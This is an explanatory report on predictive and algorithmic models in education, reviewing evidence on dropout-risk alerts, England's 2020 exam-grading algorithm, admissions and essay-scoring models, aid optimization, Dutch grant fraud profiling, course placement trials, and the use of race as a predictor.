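Recent studies outside the United States mostly compare students who got help with similar students who didn't. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) examines a system at Massey University in New Zealand that estimates daily how likely each student is to complete a qualification. Between 2022 and 2024, staff used it to choose which students to contact by phone, email or text. The researchers compared 1,859 students who got support with others in the same programs who had similar backgrounds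 and risk scores in the month before the contact.

Matching on recent scores matters because students whom staff reach are usually still studying, while some comparison students may have quietly stopped weeks earlier. Without this matching, the phone call would appear to have kept the first group enrolled. With it, students who got support failed fewer courses and earned higher grades. They also seemed to complete their qualifications faster, but that result was too uncertain to rely on. Matching can't account for things the university doesn't record, such as motivation, so the study would overstate the benefit if staff were more likely to reach students who wanted to continue.

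Susnjak and colleagues describe a Canadian study of software that gave personalized advice to about 1,000 biology students. Its estimated effects were small and varied with the matching method used to choose the comparison group. Another study in their review found that more students passed when the University of Newcastle in Australia used its prediction system, especially students with lower entry scores. But the comparison group studied in 2019, before the pandemic, and the other group studied in 2021, so the pandemic may have affected the difference.

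Stronger evidence comes from a British trial that Susnjak and colleagues also summarize. Herodotou and colleagues (2020) took Open University students whose predicted chance of completing was between 31 and 40 percent and randomly chose some to receive motivational messages or calls. The chosen students stayed enrolled at a significantly higher rate than the others. The trial doesn't show whether messages or calls would help students outside that range, such as those with a 10 percent chance.

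Many new systems lack such evidence. *Predicting Student Dropout Risk With A Dual-Modal Abrupt Behavioral Changes Approach* (2025) describes a tool that schoolteachers already use and says it greatly improves the fairness and effectiveness of education, but supports this with positive feedback from schools. The Turkish pilot described earlier can't have results on graduation yet, because its ninth-graders are years from finishing school.

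### Does a high-risk rating hurt students?

The earlier worries about stigma were that staff may expect less of a student they know is rated high-risk, and that students may lose confidence when they learn of their rating. There is some evidence on the first and very little on the second.

The Wisconsin estimate combines any harm from the high-risk label with any help it brought. If the label had discouraged teachers more than it helped students, students just below the cutoff would have graduated less often than those just above it. The interval makes a net loss of more than 2 points unlikely. But the label could still have done some harm that the extra help outweighed, and it might do more harm at a school with no help to offer.

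In the Guatemalan trial, schools that got the names of high-risk students did about as well as those that got only the training, so having the list caused no detectable harm. Haimovich and colleagues report that both the minister's letter and the training warned schools not to stigmatize these students, which may be part of the reason. After the program, principals said they expected their students to benefit more from education and felt more able to influence what happened to them. These are self-reports, and many principals didn't answer the surveys.

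None of this evidence shows what happens when students know their rating. Schools saw the DEWS ratings, principals received Guatemala's lists, and Georgia State's students couldn't see their risk scores. Purdue showed students a red light, but its reported retention figures don't establish whether the light discouraged anyone.

The research on teachers' expectations described earlier is indirect evidence, because it measured what teachers already believed. To learn whether risk scores change those beliefs, researchers would need to show the scores to some teachers and not others, then compare how the two groups judged similar students.

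The Georgia State trial also provides some evidence on whether alerts steer students away from difficult subjects. In spring 2020, 16 percent of Black students in the trial were majoring in science, technology, engineering or math, the same share as other students. Ithaka S+R found the same among students who received MAAPS advising. This suggests that the more intensive advising didn't push Black students out of those majors, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the alerts themselves, because the comparison group's advisers also used data to guide their advice.

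Students' accounts illustrate the worry that risk labels discourage students, but they don't measure the effect. Maurice Newton told The Markup that the words "high risk" don't motivate students of color to graduate and discourage those who are already struggling. Mia Townsend described a counselor who wouldn't recommend her for advanced courses after a year of uneven grades. With encouragement from Newton and her parents, she enrolled in advanced literature and psychology anyway, and said she was enjoying both. Her account doesn't connect the counselor's decision to DEWS, and the counselor judged her by her past grades, as schools did long before they had risk scores.

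## What happens when models decide admission, aid, placement or grades?

An institution that uses a model to select students may never learn that a low prediction was wrong, because the student gets no chance to disprove it. In 2020, a model graded students across England for exams they did not take.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which students usually take at eighteen and universities rely on to decide whom to admit. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and to rank the students in each class.

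The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A levels with the top grade, A*, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51 to 65 percent. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual later interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students at the stricter ones. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but used a model to decide how many of each grade a school would get.

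Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation. For each school and subject, the model did the following:

1. It took the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. It adjusted them for this year's students. National records show which A-level grades usually follow from which results at sixteen. If this year's students had done better at sixteen than earlier ones, the school got more high grades.
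3. It handed out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It shifted the grade boundaries for the whole country to bring the national totals close to a forecast.

The first two steps come down to one formula for the share of students at a given grade or above:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the school's past share, q is the share predicted from national records for this year's students, and p is the share predicted the same way for earlier students. The weight r is the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could find. In Ofqual's example, a school has 35 students, and 42.7 percent of its earlier students got a B or above. The formula gives 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5 percent, or 17 students. The student ranked 17th gets a B and the one ranked 18th gets a C, whatever grades their teachers proposed. The student ranked last fails, largely because 4 of the school's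 89 earlier students had failed.

A student's own results at sixteen affected only the total for her group. If nobody at a school has had an A* for three years, and the current class's earlier results resemble those of past classes, then q equals p and the school gets no A*. The best student in a class of 20 there would get an A at most, however good she was, unless the national adjustment moved the boundary. At a school where 20 percent of students usually get an A*, the student ranked fourth in a class of 20 would get one.

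Ofqual tested the model against actual 2019 exam results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than 10 entries, the model put more than 90 percent of students within one grade of their actual result. Being within one grade is a loose standard, because a student can lose a university place over one grade. Nobody could test the 2020 grades this way, because there were no exam results.

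### Small classes and private schools

The model had little data for small classes, so Ofqual relied more on teachers there. It took the harmonic mean of the size of this year's class and the number of earlier students, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If the result was below 5, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set the school's grades. In between, Ofqual mixed the two. A class of 8 at a school with 24 earlier students has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30 percent.

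Exempting small classes was statistically sensible, since the results of three or four past students are almost useless for predicting the next student's. But the teachers' grades were generous, so the exemption gave students in small classes an advantage. Ofqual foresaw this and considered offsetting it with harsher grades in larger classes, but decided against that because it would have penalized the students there.

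Small classes are more common in some subjects than in others, and more common at private schools. Among schools offering Latin, 72 percent had a class small enough for full exemption, compared with 9 percent of those offering mathematics. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that 8,242 of 98,966 A-level entries from private schools (8 percent) were in fully exempt classes, compared with 720 of 119,048 (0.6 percent) at sixth-form colleges, which are large public colleges for students aged sixteen to eighteen.

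| Type of school | Teachers' grades lowered by the model | A or above in 2019 | A or above, model's grades | A or above, final grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private | 34% | 43% | 49% | 60% |
| Comprehensive | 41% | 20% | 22% | 33% |
| Sixth-form college | 40% | 22% | 22% | 32% |
| Further education college | 46% | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Full exemption explains only part of the private schools' gain. Without the fully exempt classes, the model would still have given an A or above to about 48 percent of private-school entries, well above the 2019 figure. Partly exempt classes probably account for some of the rest. Ofqual estimated from 2019 entries that nearly one in five A-level students nationally was in a class small enough for teachers' grades to count at least partly.

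Across all schools, the model lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' grades: 35.6 percent by one grade, 3.3 percent by two, and 0.2 percent (more than a thousand grades) by three or more. It raised 2.2 percent. Of about 275,000 students, some 192,000 received at least one grade that differed from their teachers'.

### Did the model widen the gap between richer and poorer students?

The answer depends on the comparison. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides students into three groups of roughly equal size by how poor their neighborhoods are. These are the results for the poorest and the least poor groups:

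| | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or above, poorest | 20.0% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| A or above, least poor | 27.6% | 39.7% | 28.3% |
| Gap | 7.6 points | 8.4 points | 7.3 points |
| C or above, poorest | 72.6% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| C or above, least poor | 80.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Gap | 7.7 points | 4.3 points | 6.4 points |

The model narrowed the gap slightly at both A and C compared with the 2019 exams. Compared with the teachers' grades, it narrowed the gap at A but widened it at C. It lowered 10.4 percent of the poorest group's entries from a C or better to below a C, compared with 8.3 percent of the least poor group's, partly because the least poor students already had high grades, which left their teachers less room to be generous.

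Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence of bias, because the gaps between groups resembled those of earlier years. This is a weak test, since a model that copies each school's past results will also reproduce most of the gaps in them. Group averages also can't show whether the model lowered a strong student's grade because of her school. Ofqual had no neighborhood data for 16 percent of entries. These probably include most private-school students, since England's national pupil database holds little about their backgrounds, so the comparison largely misses the schools that gained most.

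Students received their grades on August 13, 2020, and four days later Ofqual dropped the model. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020), Taylor said the approach had caused "real anguish and damaged public confidence" and that Ofqual was "extremely sorry". Each student would get the teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

After the model was dropped, about 98 percent of entries received the teachers' grade. As a result, the gap between the poorest and least poor groups shrank to roughly 4 points at C or above but grew to about 8 points at A or above, a little wider than in 2019. Private schools had the largest rise at A among major school types, 17 points above their 2019 results. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that average grades rose most at schools with lower past results, probably because they had more room to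 rise. Dropping the model therefore helped many students from poor neighborhoods, but the top grades went even more disproportionately to the students who usually get them.

### Admissions: GRADE and the AI essay readers

In 2013 the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a model called GRADE to help choose its PhD students. Waters and Miikkulainen explain in *GRADE* that the department had too many applicants for its traditional review. The model learned from past admissions decisions and predicted how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. It turned the prediction into a score like those human reviewers gave, and listed the parts of the application that most influenced the prediction. Reviewers could then spend most of their time on borderline cases. The department's total reviewing time fell by at least 74 percent.

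GRADE predicted the committee's decision, not success in the program. If earlier committees had undervalued applicants from little-known universities, GRADE would have learned to do the same, and doing so would have raised its measured accuracy. This is label bias if the goal is to identify applicants who would become good researchers.

On December 1, 2020, the department announced that it had dropped GRADE, in reply to a widely shared criticism on Twitter. According to Texas Standard, it had stopped using the model early that year. In its statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the department said it was "aware of the potential to encode bias" in such systems. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed thought it should never have used the model. Neither side produced figures on which applicants had lost places because of GRADE, so the case is evidence of a badly chosen target outcome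 but not of a measured harm.

Newer admission tools read essays. Virginia Tech announced in 2025 that it would use an AI model to score applicants' short essays, starting with students entering in autumn 2026. One person and the model now score each essay, instead of two people, and a second person steps in if their scores differ by more than two points. Staff still make the final decision. This arrangement will catch large disagreements, but not a bias that the model shares with the human reader. The model is likely to share such biases because the university trained it on past essays and its own scoring guide.

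Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income and SAT scores*, analyzed 60,000 applications to the University of California. They found that essay content was more strongly related to family income than SAT scores were. A model that rewards the topics and phrasing of successful past essays could therefore favor richer applicants even without data on income, because essay content can act as a proxy for it.

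Some evidence also favors these tools. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023), Lira, Gardner and colleagues had people read 3,131 essays about activities outside class and mark signs of qualities such as leadership and perseverance. They trained language models to reproduce these marks, which the models did about equally well across demographic groups. The researchers then used the models to score 309,594 past applicants. The scores slightly improved predictions of who graduated within six years, even after accounting for test scores and other information. Predicting graduation is a better test than matching an admissions office's decisions, because graduation is an outcome the university cares about. But the applicants wrote their essays without knowing that a machine would score them, and before chatbots could write for them, so the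 study doesn't show how well the scores would work once applicants adapt.

### Scholarships: predicting who will pay

Enrollment-management firms supply the models that many American colleges use for "financial aid optimization". Engler (2021), in the Brookings Institution article *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, explains that the models predict how likely each admitted student is to enroll at different prices. The college then chooses the discounts that best meet its targets for revenue, class size and test scores.

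With invented numbers, suppose tuition is $30,000 and the college can offer one $10,000 scholarship:

| | Chance of enrolling without it | Chance of enrolling with it | Expected revenue without it | Expected revenue with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student from a well-off family | 10% | 25% | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Student from a poor family | 5% | 10% | $1,500 | $2,000 |

The scholarship raises expected revenue by $2,000 if it goes to the well-off student and by $500 if it goes to the poor one, who still couldn't afford the remaining $20,000. A college that maximizes revenue therefore gives it to the well-off student. The harm comes from the college's choice to maximize revenue, and it can occur even if the model is perfectly accurate and has the same error rates for rich and poor students.

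A poor student may also get less aid than she needs if the model predicts that she will enroll anyway, perhaps because she lives nearby and visited the campus twice. Engler warns that this can lead students to take on more debt or drop out, and that a model trained only to predict enrollment doesn't account for those outcomes.

Evidence that money affects graduation is much stronger than evidence about the software. *Looking beyond Enrollment* (Castleman and Long, 2016) compared Florida students whose families fell just under and just over the limit for a need-based grant of $1,300. Those who qualified were 22 percent more likely to earn a bachelor's degree within six years. *Reducing Income Inequality in Educational Attainment* (Goldrick-Rab, Kelchen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a Wisconsin program offering $3,500 a year by lottery to low-income students at public universities raised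 the share who graduated in four years from 16 to 21 percent.

In a larger experiment, a private foundation in Nebraska gave generous scholarships at random to applicants, mostly from low-income families. *Marginal Effects of Merit Aid for Low-Income Students* (Angrist, Autor and Pallais, 2022) found that the awards raised bachelor's degree completion by about 8 percentage points among students aiming for four-year colleges. Most of the money went to students who would have graduated anyway, and the gains were largest among those who were otherwise unlikely to start a four-year program.

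These studies suggest that moving aid from poor students to richer ones would keep some poor students from graduating. But they tested grants, not aid-optimization software. To measure the software's effect on the graduation gap, researchers would have to compare colleges, or groups of students within a college, with and without it. A college could also use the same kind of model to find the students for whom $1,300 makes the difference between graduating and dropping out, which could narrow the gap.

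### Fraud checks on Dutch student grants

Models can also be used to choose which students to investigate for misusing aid. In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents have been able to get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a score for the risk of grant misuse to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to have moved out.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe how it worked:

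1. A set of fixed rules gave each student between 0 and 180 points, based on the type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents got more.
2. Students with 60 points or more counted as high-risk.
3. DUO's staff went through the list and picked students to investigate, following written instructions.
4. Inspectors visited the chosen students' homes. If DUO decided that a student didn't live there, it treated the grant as misused.

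The rules didn't mention ethnicity and used no machine learning. But two of the three criteria acted as proxies for ethnicity, because students whose families came from outside Europe were more often in vocational education and more often lived close to their parents.

In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported on students who were fighting DUO's decisions with the help of lawyers. The lawyers had told them that 367 of their 376 clients had a migration background, as Algorithm Audit, the organization that DUO then hired to investigate, recounts. DUO stopped using the score at once. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) traces what happened to 248,650 students who received the larger grant in 2014. It compares students who were born outside Europe, or had a parent who was, with students of Dutch origin. The first group was:

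- 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk score
- 6.2 times as likely to be on the list that staff picked by hand
- 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong

Most of the disparity therefore arose after the model had scored the students, so an audit of the score alone would have found the twofold difference but missed the sixfold one. Even among students with a high-risk score, staff were 5.5 times as likely to pick those of non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The instructions may explain part of the disparity. For example, staff were supposed to leave out student residences and look at addresses where a student was registered with relatives.

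The data can't show whether students of non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO could confirm misuse only among students it had checked, and it had checked this group far more, so it also found more misuse there. A large enough random sample would have settled the question, but DUO's was too small. Because Holstege and colleagues had confirmed results for only 3,179 of nearly 300,000 students, they compared how often each group got a high-risk score, which is a test of statistical parity, rather than how often the score was wrong.

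Holstege and colleagues also tried to find the bias without using data on origin, which many organizations may not hold. Their tool repeatedly splits students into clusters with similar education, age and distance from home, seeking those whose rates of high-risk scores differ most from the rest. It then tests the differences on students set aside at the start. It found three clusters among the 214,599 students it covered. In the cluster with the highest rate, 50 percent had a high-risk score, and an estimated 41 percent were of non-European background. In the cluster with the lowest rate, which consisted entirely of university students, the figures were 3 and 10 percent. The tool shows auditors which groups to examine, but it can't determine whether a difference is discrimination.

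In March 2024 the education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule had put one group at a disadvantage. The minister also said that DUO and the ministry had designed the process without a proper basis. According to a later answer to parliament, the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak to justify including it in the score. The government apologized and set aside 61 million euros for compensation. Wrongly accused students lost money and time, but the audits didn't track their studies, so we don't know how many dropped out or whether the checks affected achievement gaps.

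### A trial of algorithmic placement at seven colleges

The best evidence that a model can help with selection decisions comes from American community colleges. New students there often take a short placement test, and those with low scores have to start in remedial courses, which cost tuition but don't count toward a degree. The tests are poor predictors, and many students who could have passed the regular course end up in a remedial one. Black and Hispanic students are more likely to be placed in remedial courses.

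Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez (2021), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, compared placement by predictive models with the usual placement by test at seven community colleges in New York State. They used the colleges' records to fit models that predicted whether a student would pass the regular course in mathematics or English, based on test scores, high school grades and other information, such as the time since the student had left school. Each college chose its own cutoffs. The researchers then randomly assigned more than 12,000 new students to one of the two placement methods.

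The models predicted success better than the tests did, and they put substantially more students into regular courses without lowering the pass rate. Gaps between demographic groups in placement generally narrowed, though not in every comparison. *Who Should Take College-Level Courses?* (2020), a companion report by Barnett, Kopko and colleagues, reports that in English the model placed about four in ten students higher than the test would have, and about 7 percent lower. In mathematics, it placed 14 percent higher and 7 percent lower.

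After three terms, students whom the model had placed in English were about 5 percentage points more likely to have passed the regular course with at least a C. The gain was about 7 points for Black students, 4.5 points for low-income students with federal Pell grants, and 3 points for students without Pell grants. This suggests that the gaps shrank, but differences of about 2 points between groups could easily be due to chance. In mathematics, the early gains had disappeared by the third term.

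It's less clear that better prediction caused the gains. Students whom the model moved up were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to pass a regular course within three terms than similar students in the comparison group, while those it moved down were 8 to 10 points less likely to. If the gains came from matching students to the right course, those it moved down should have benefited too, or at least lost less. A simpler explanation is that most students near the cutoff do better when they start in the regular course.

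In another trial that supports this, *Should Students Assessed as Needing Remedial Mathematics Take College-Level Quantitative Courses Instead?*, Logue, Watanabe-Rose and Douglas (2016) randomly assigned students at the City University of New York who would normally have taken remedial algebra. Some took college-level statistics with an extra workshop instead, and about 56 percent of them passed, compared with 39 percent of those in remedial algebra. A college could therefore get much of the benefit without any model, by lowering its cutoff or ending compulsory remedial courses. But the earlier New York trial shows that replacing a flawed test with a better forecast needn't harm underserved students, and that it can help them when the new cutoffs let more of them into college-level courses.

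### What admissions simulations can show

Colleges rarely let researchers run trials on whom they admit. Most studies therefore take past applications and calculate whom a model would have chosen. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims did this for a selective American university, with about 13,000 applications. Admissions offices have often used test scores to sort a large pool into groups before anyone reads the files, but this became harder when colleges made the tests optional. Lee and colleagues trained a model on the university's past decisions and compared it with a rule based on SAT scores. The model was better at picking out the applicants whom the university had admitted, and the demographic makeup of its top group matched that of the last admitted class. (Simulations that take race out of such a model get a different mix of applicants.)

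As with GRADE, the comparison treats the admissions office's past choices as correct. It shows that a model could help a university repeat those choices with less reading, which is useful when there are many applications. It can't show that the model would find students who'd do better in college, or that the university's usual mix of students is fair.

A researcher who wants to know which applicants would do well has to predict grades or graduation, but the university has those records only for students who enrolled. Suppose a college admitted a class of 1,000 students and 800 graduated. A new model would have replaced 100 of the 1,000 with applicants the college rejected. Of the 900 students the model would have kept, 740 graduated, as did 60 of the 100 it would have replaced. Nobody knows how many of the 100 rejected applicants would have graduated. The class's graduation rate would have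 been 74 percent if none had and 84 percent if all had. The actual rate was 80 percent, so the records don't show whether the model's class would have done better or worse.

Researchers usually estimate how rejected applicants would have done by assuming they would have matched admitted applicants with similar records. These estimates can be too high or too low. Suppose a college admits only 100 of its 1,000 applicants with low test scores, choosing those with exceptional recommendations, and 80 of them graduate. A model that uses test scores but not recommendations will predict that low scorers have an 80 percent chance of graduating, which will be too high for the other 900. If admissions readers have been turning down strong applicants because they don't recognize their schools, the model may underestimate those applicants. Its training data will include few graduates from those schools,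 and the error can't be corrected until the college admits more students from them.

In both fraud checks and course placement, the records show outcomes for only some students. DUO learned nothing about students it didn't visit, and the records used to train the New York models showed how students did in regular courses only if the old rules had let them in. The New York trial avoided this problem because some students whom the test would have held back took the regular course, so the researchers could see how they did.

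There are several ways to learn how rejected applicants would have done if a college had admitted them. The college can admit a few applicants near the cutoff at random. Researchers can follow rejected applicants to the colleges they attended, though a student who graduates from one college might not have graduated from another. They can also study a rule that admitted people whom the usual process would have rejected.

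*Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (Bleemer, 2021) examines a University of California admissions policy that ran from 2001 to 2011. The policy gave a large advantage to students in the top 4 percent of their high school class, whatever their test scores. The paper compares applicants just inside and just outside the top 4 percent at high schools that sent few students to selective campuses. Students admitted to a selective campus because of the policy had SAT scores at about the 12th percentile of their classmates there, and about half were from underrepresented minority groups. Attending the selective campus raised their chance of earning a degree within five years by about 30 percentage points, compared with the less selective colleges they would otherwise have attended. Some of that gain may come from the extra resources at selective campuses, and students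 with equally low scores who weren't near the top of their class might not have gained as much.

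## Should a model be given race, income or disability?

A college can use a protected attribute such as race or disability to predict students' results, or it can record the attribute only to check the predictions for bias. The same choice applies to family income, which discrimination law often doesn't cover.

### Reasons to leave them out

A model that uses race can give different scores to two students with identical academic records. McConvey and colleagues' fictional first-generation student is flagged largely for things she can't change, and they write that she would take the flag as a judgment that she doesn't belong. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, add that students who reached college despite obstacles may be more likely to succeed than their group's history suggests.

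Using race also carries a legal risk. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told García Mathewson, in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that a stigmatizing label based partly on race could violate students' civil rights if it brings them no demonstrable benefit.

The attribute may also be unnecessary. Perdomo told García Mathewson that in Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts predict dropout as reliably as data on individual students. The state could then direct money to struggling schools without labeling any student by race. But this works because Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, so data about a school also reflect its students' race.

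### Reasons to put them in

Iris Palmer of New America, a think tank, told The Markup that removing race from a model doesn't necessarily improve matters, because proxies for race remain.

Another reason is that the same record can mean different things in different groups. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a firm whose managers rate men fairly but give every woman the lowest rating. A model that isn't given employees' sex has to treat all ratings alike, so it underestimates the women. If it is given their sex, it can learn from past sales that women's ratings predict nothing, and ignore them. A college model that uses teachers' recommendations could go wrong in the same way.

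The paper also compares two applicants who both score 1,100 on the SAT, one from a rich suburb and one from a poor, violent neighborhood in Chicago. It argues that the second applicant must have needed more effort and persistence to reach that score, and that a model without information about background has to treat the two scores as equal. Her effort is a good reason for an admissions reader to admire her, but a model predicts results, and the same score may predict lower grades for her if she still has to work long hours in college. Only data can show whether students like her get higher or lower grades than richer students with the same score.

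Race may also be a proxy for factors colleges haven't recorded. Gándara and Anahideh point out that prediction models often lack data on campus climate and family support, although both may matter especially to minority students. This information would be more useful to an adviser than a student's race, because it suggests what help to offer.

### Why race helped one Virginia model and not the other

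The race-blind models that Bird and colleagues built for Virginia's community colleges overestimated Black students' chances relative to white students with similar scores. The researchers tried adding race as a predictor, and they also tried fitting separate models for Black and white students so that every predictor could have a different weight in each group.

Adding race and fitting separate models both significantly reduced the bias in the course model, especially among the riskiest students. In the degree model, adding race slightly increased the bias, and fitting separate models increased it much more, except when the college flagged more than half of all students. Accuracy barely changed in either model. The AUC for Black students in the course model was 0.777 without race, 0.777 with it and 0.778 with separate models, so a college that checked only accuracy would have concluded that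 race made no difference.

The two models responded differently because they gave race different weights. In the course model, being Black had a weight of −0.3, which lowers the odds of passing by about a quarter, so a student whose chance would otherwise be 60 percent gets about 53 percent. In the degree model the weight was only −0.03, which would lower a 60 percent chance to about 59 percent, and it wasn't statistically significant. Yet the racial gap was larger in degree completion (39 percent of white students and 22 percent of Black students finished) than in passing courses (80 and 69 percent). A large gap in results therefore doesn't mean that race will add information to a model, because the other predictors may already account for the gap.

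Bird and colleagues conclude that something missing from the course data was related to both race and passing. One possibility is parents' education and financial aid history, which the degree model included and the course model didn't. The researchers left financial aid out of the course model because it didn't improve performance in early versions. But adding race didn't improve accuracy either, and it still changed which students ranked as most at risk.

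The separate degree models would also take help away from some Black students who needed it if each group had its own ranking. Flagging the riskiest tenth of each group would flag exactly 10 percent of Black students, but the shared model had put significantly more than 10 percent of them in the riskiest tenth. A college could avoid this by using separate models but ranking all its students on one list by predicted chance.

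When the college uses the model to offer tutoring, the −0.3 weight helps Black students, because lower predicted success brings tutoring to more of them. If the college used the same course model to choose students for an honors class, the weight would keep some Black students out. The weight might make the scores better calibrated in both cases, but the achievement gap would be more likely to narrow with tutoring and widen with honors selection.

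### A test with 117,000 students

Yu and colleagues studied a large American public university with 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 online. After each student's first term, the researchers' models predicted whether the student would return the following autumn. One version used 58 predictors, including gender, minority status, financial need and whether the student was the first in the family to attend college, and the other left those four out.

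The two versions were almost equally accurate. Both identified 54.1 percent of the on-campus students who left. Among online students who left, the version with the four attributes identified 67.3 percent and the version without them identified 67.1 percent. Including the attributes did not measurably change the differences in error rates between groups.

The four attributes predicted little by themselves, because the groups' dropout rates on campus differed by only a few percentage points. The other predictors partly indicated a student's gender, but they indicated little about whether the student was from a minority group, had high financial need or was the first in their family to attend college. Leaving an attribute out may therefore remove more information at one college than at another.

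Including the attributes did shift students slightly on the risk list. These are the average changes among the 14,275 on-campus students used for testing:

| Group | Did not return | Change in place on the risk list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First in family to attend college | 17.9% | Down 62 |
| Not first in family | 13.5% | Up 27 |
| Underrepresented minority | 16.8% | Down 23 |
| White or Asian | 13.7% | Up 13 |
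| High financial need | 17.0% | Down 7 |
| Lower financial need | 12.8% | Up 7 |

A higher place on the list means a higher predicted risk. Yu and colleagues see these shifts as a marginal gain in fairness, because the groups that leave more often got slightly lower risk scores, and they recommend including the attributes. That makes sense for an admissions office, but a support program would be moving first-generation students away from help although they leave more often. This would be right only if the version without the attributes had overestimated their risk. Yu and colleagues compared error rates, not calibration, so their results don't show whether it had. The shifts are also tiny, with 62 places making up less than half a percent of the list.

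Changing the type of model can have a much larger effect on who is flagged. In earlier work on predicting dropout, described in Education Next (2021), Bird and colleagues found that XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, gave a high-risk rating to only 60 percent of the students whom a linear regression rated high-risk. *Rashomon effect in Educational Research* (2024) cites research showing that models with similar accuracy can also produce different gaps between demographic groups. So a college that tests a model with and without race should also refit the same version several times to see how much the list of flagged students changes by chance.

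The 2024 paper also reports that demographic information matters more when a college has no data from online learning platforms. That fits the Virginia finding that race-blind models were most biased for first-term students. Demographic attributes may therefore help a model most when a college knows least about a student, but that is also when a label based on her group is hardest to justify to her.

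### Race as a predictor in commercial software

In 2021 The Markup reported that many large universities were using race to predict dropout with EAB's Navigate, software that more than 500 universities used. According to the reporter, Todd Feathers, EAB trained a separate model for each university on two to ten or more years of that university's records. He obtained risk scores from four large public universities and found that the software labeled Black students high-risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Several schools used race as a "high impact predictor", one of the variables with the most influence on the score.

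Ed Venit, an EAB executive, replied that universities chose which variables to use, and that the option to include race was meant to make racial disparities visible so that universities would act on them, according to The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021). That defense is weak, because administrators at several universities, including Texas A&M, didn't know that their models used race. A college could also see the disparities by comparing graduation rates, without using race in individual students' scores.

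The Markup's figures don't show that the scores were wrong, or how much of the difference came from using race. Virginia's race-blind models also flagged Black students more often. The stronger objection to using race is that Navigate also compared a student's risk across majors, so a forecast lowered by race could count against a student who wanted to study engineering.

Texas A&M said it would remove the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for models without race. The University of Houston made no changes.

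### Georgia State's race-blind alerts

Georgia State also bought its system from EAB, but chose to leave race out. Tim Renick, the vice president in charge of student success, told the student newspaper, The Signal, that the model uses only the university's academic data, such as grades and courses, and never demographics or high school results (*Your data says a lot about you*). In *Under a Watchful Eye* (Barshay and Aslanian, 2019), Renick says that Black, Latino, first-generation and low-income students had graduated at or above the university's overall rate for four years. In about 2006, the graduation rate was 18 percent for Black men and 32 percent for white students.

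Georgia State's experience shows that a college can close a large gap while using a race-blind model, but not that leaving race out helped. The university tripled its number of advisers over the same period, and it had no comparison group of students who got alerts from a model that used race.

Race-blind alerts can still lead to steering. Barshay and Aslanian describe Keenan Robinson, a student with a B average who wanted to study nursing. The system rated his plan risky, and his adviser pointed him toward respiratory therapy, which he liked but which pays about $11,000 a year less on average. Black students made up more than 40 percent of the university and almost half of respiratory therapy graduates, but only a third of nursing graduates. Faculty choose the nursing students, so these shares don't show that the alerts caused the difference. The university says that students who don't get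 into nursing now graduate at a much higher rate. Robinson still faced a trade-off between improving his odds of graduating and pursuing the degree he wanted, which leaving race out of the model did not resolve.

### Race in admissions models

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a college that cares about equity should still use the most accurate prediction it can get, with race as an input if that improves accuracy. They argue that the college should pursue equity when it uses the predictions, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group.

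Suppose an underserved group has 200 applicants. Of the 100 with high test scores and average grades, 60 would graduate, compared with 80 of the 100 with high grades and average test scores. Among majority applicants, test scores predict graduation better than grades do, so a race-blind model fitted mostly to them ranks the high scorers first in both groups. If the college uses this model to admit 100 students from the underserved group, it admits the high scorers, and 40 of them fail to graduate. With a race-aware model, it admits the students with high grades, and only 20 fail to graduate. It could also admit all 100 of those students and 50 of the high scorers, which would give it 150 underserved students instead of 100, with 40 still failing to graduate.

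Kleinberg and colleagues report an example with college admissions data in which giving a model variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* adds that a college that ranks applicants separately by group can calculate how much a diversity target would change the average grades of admitted students.

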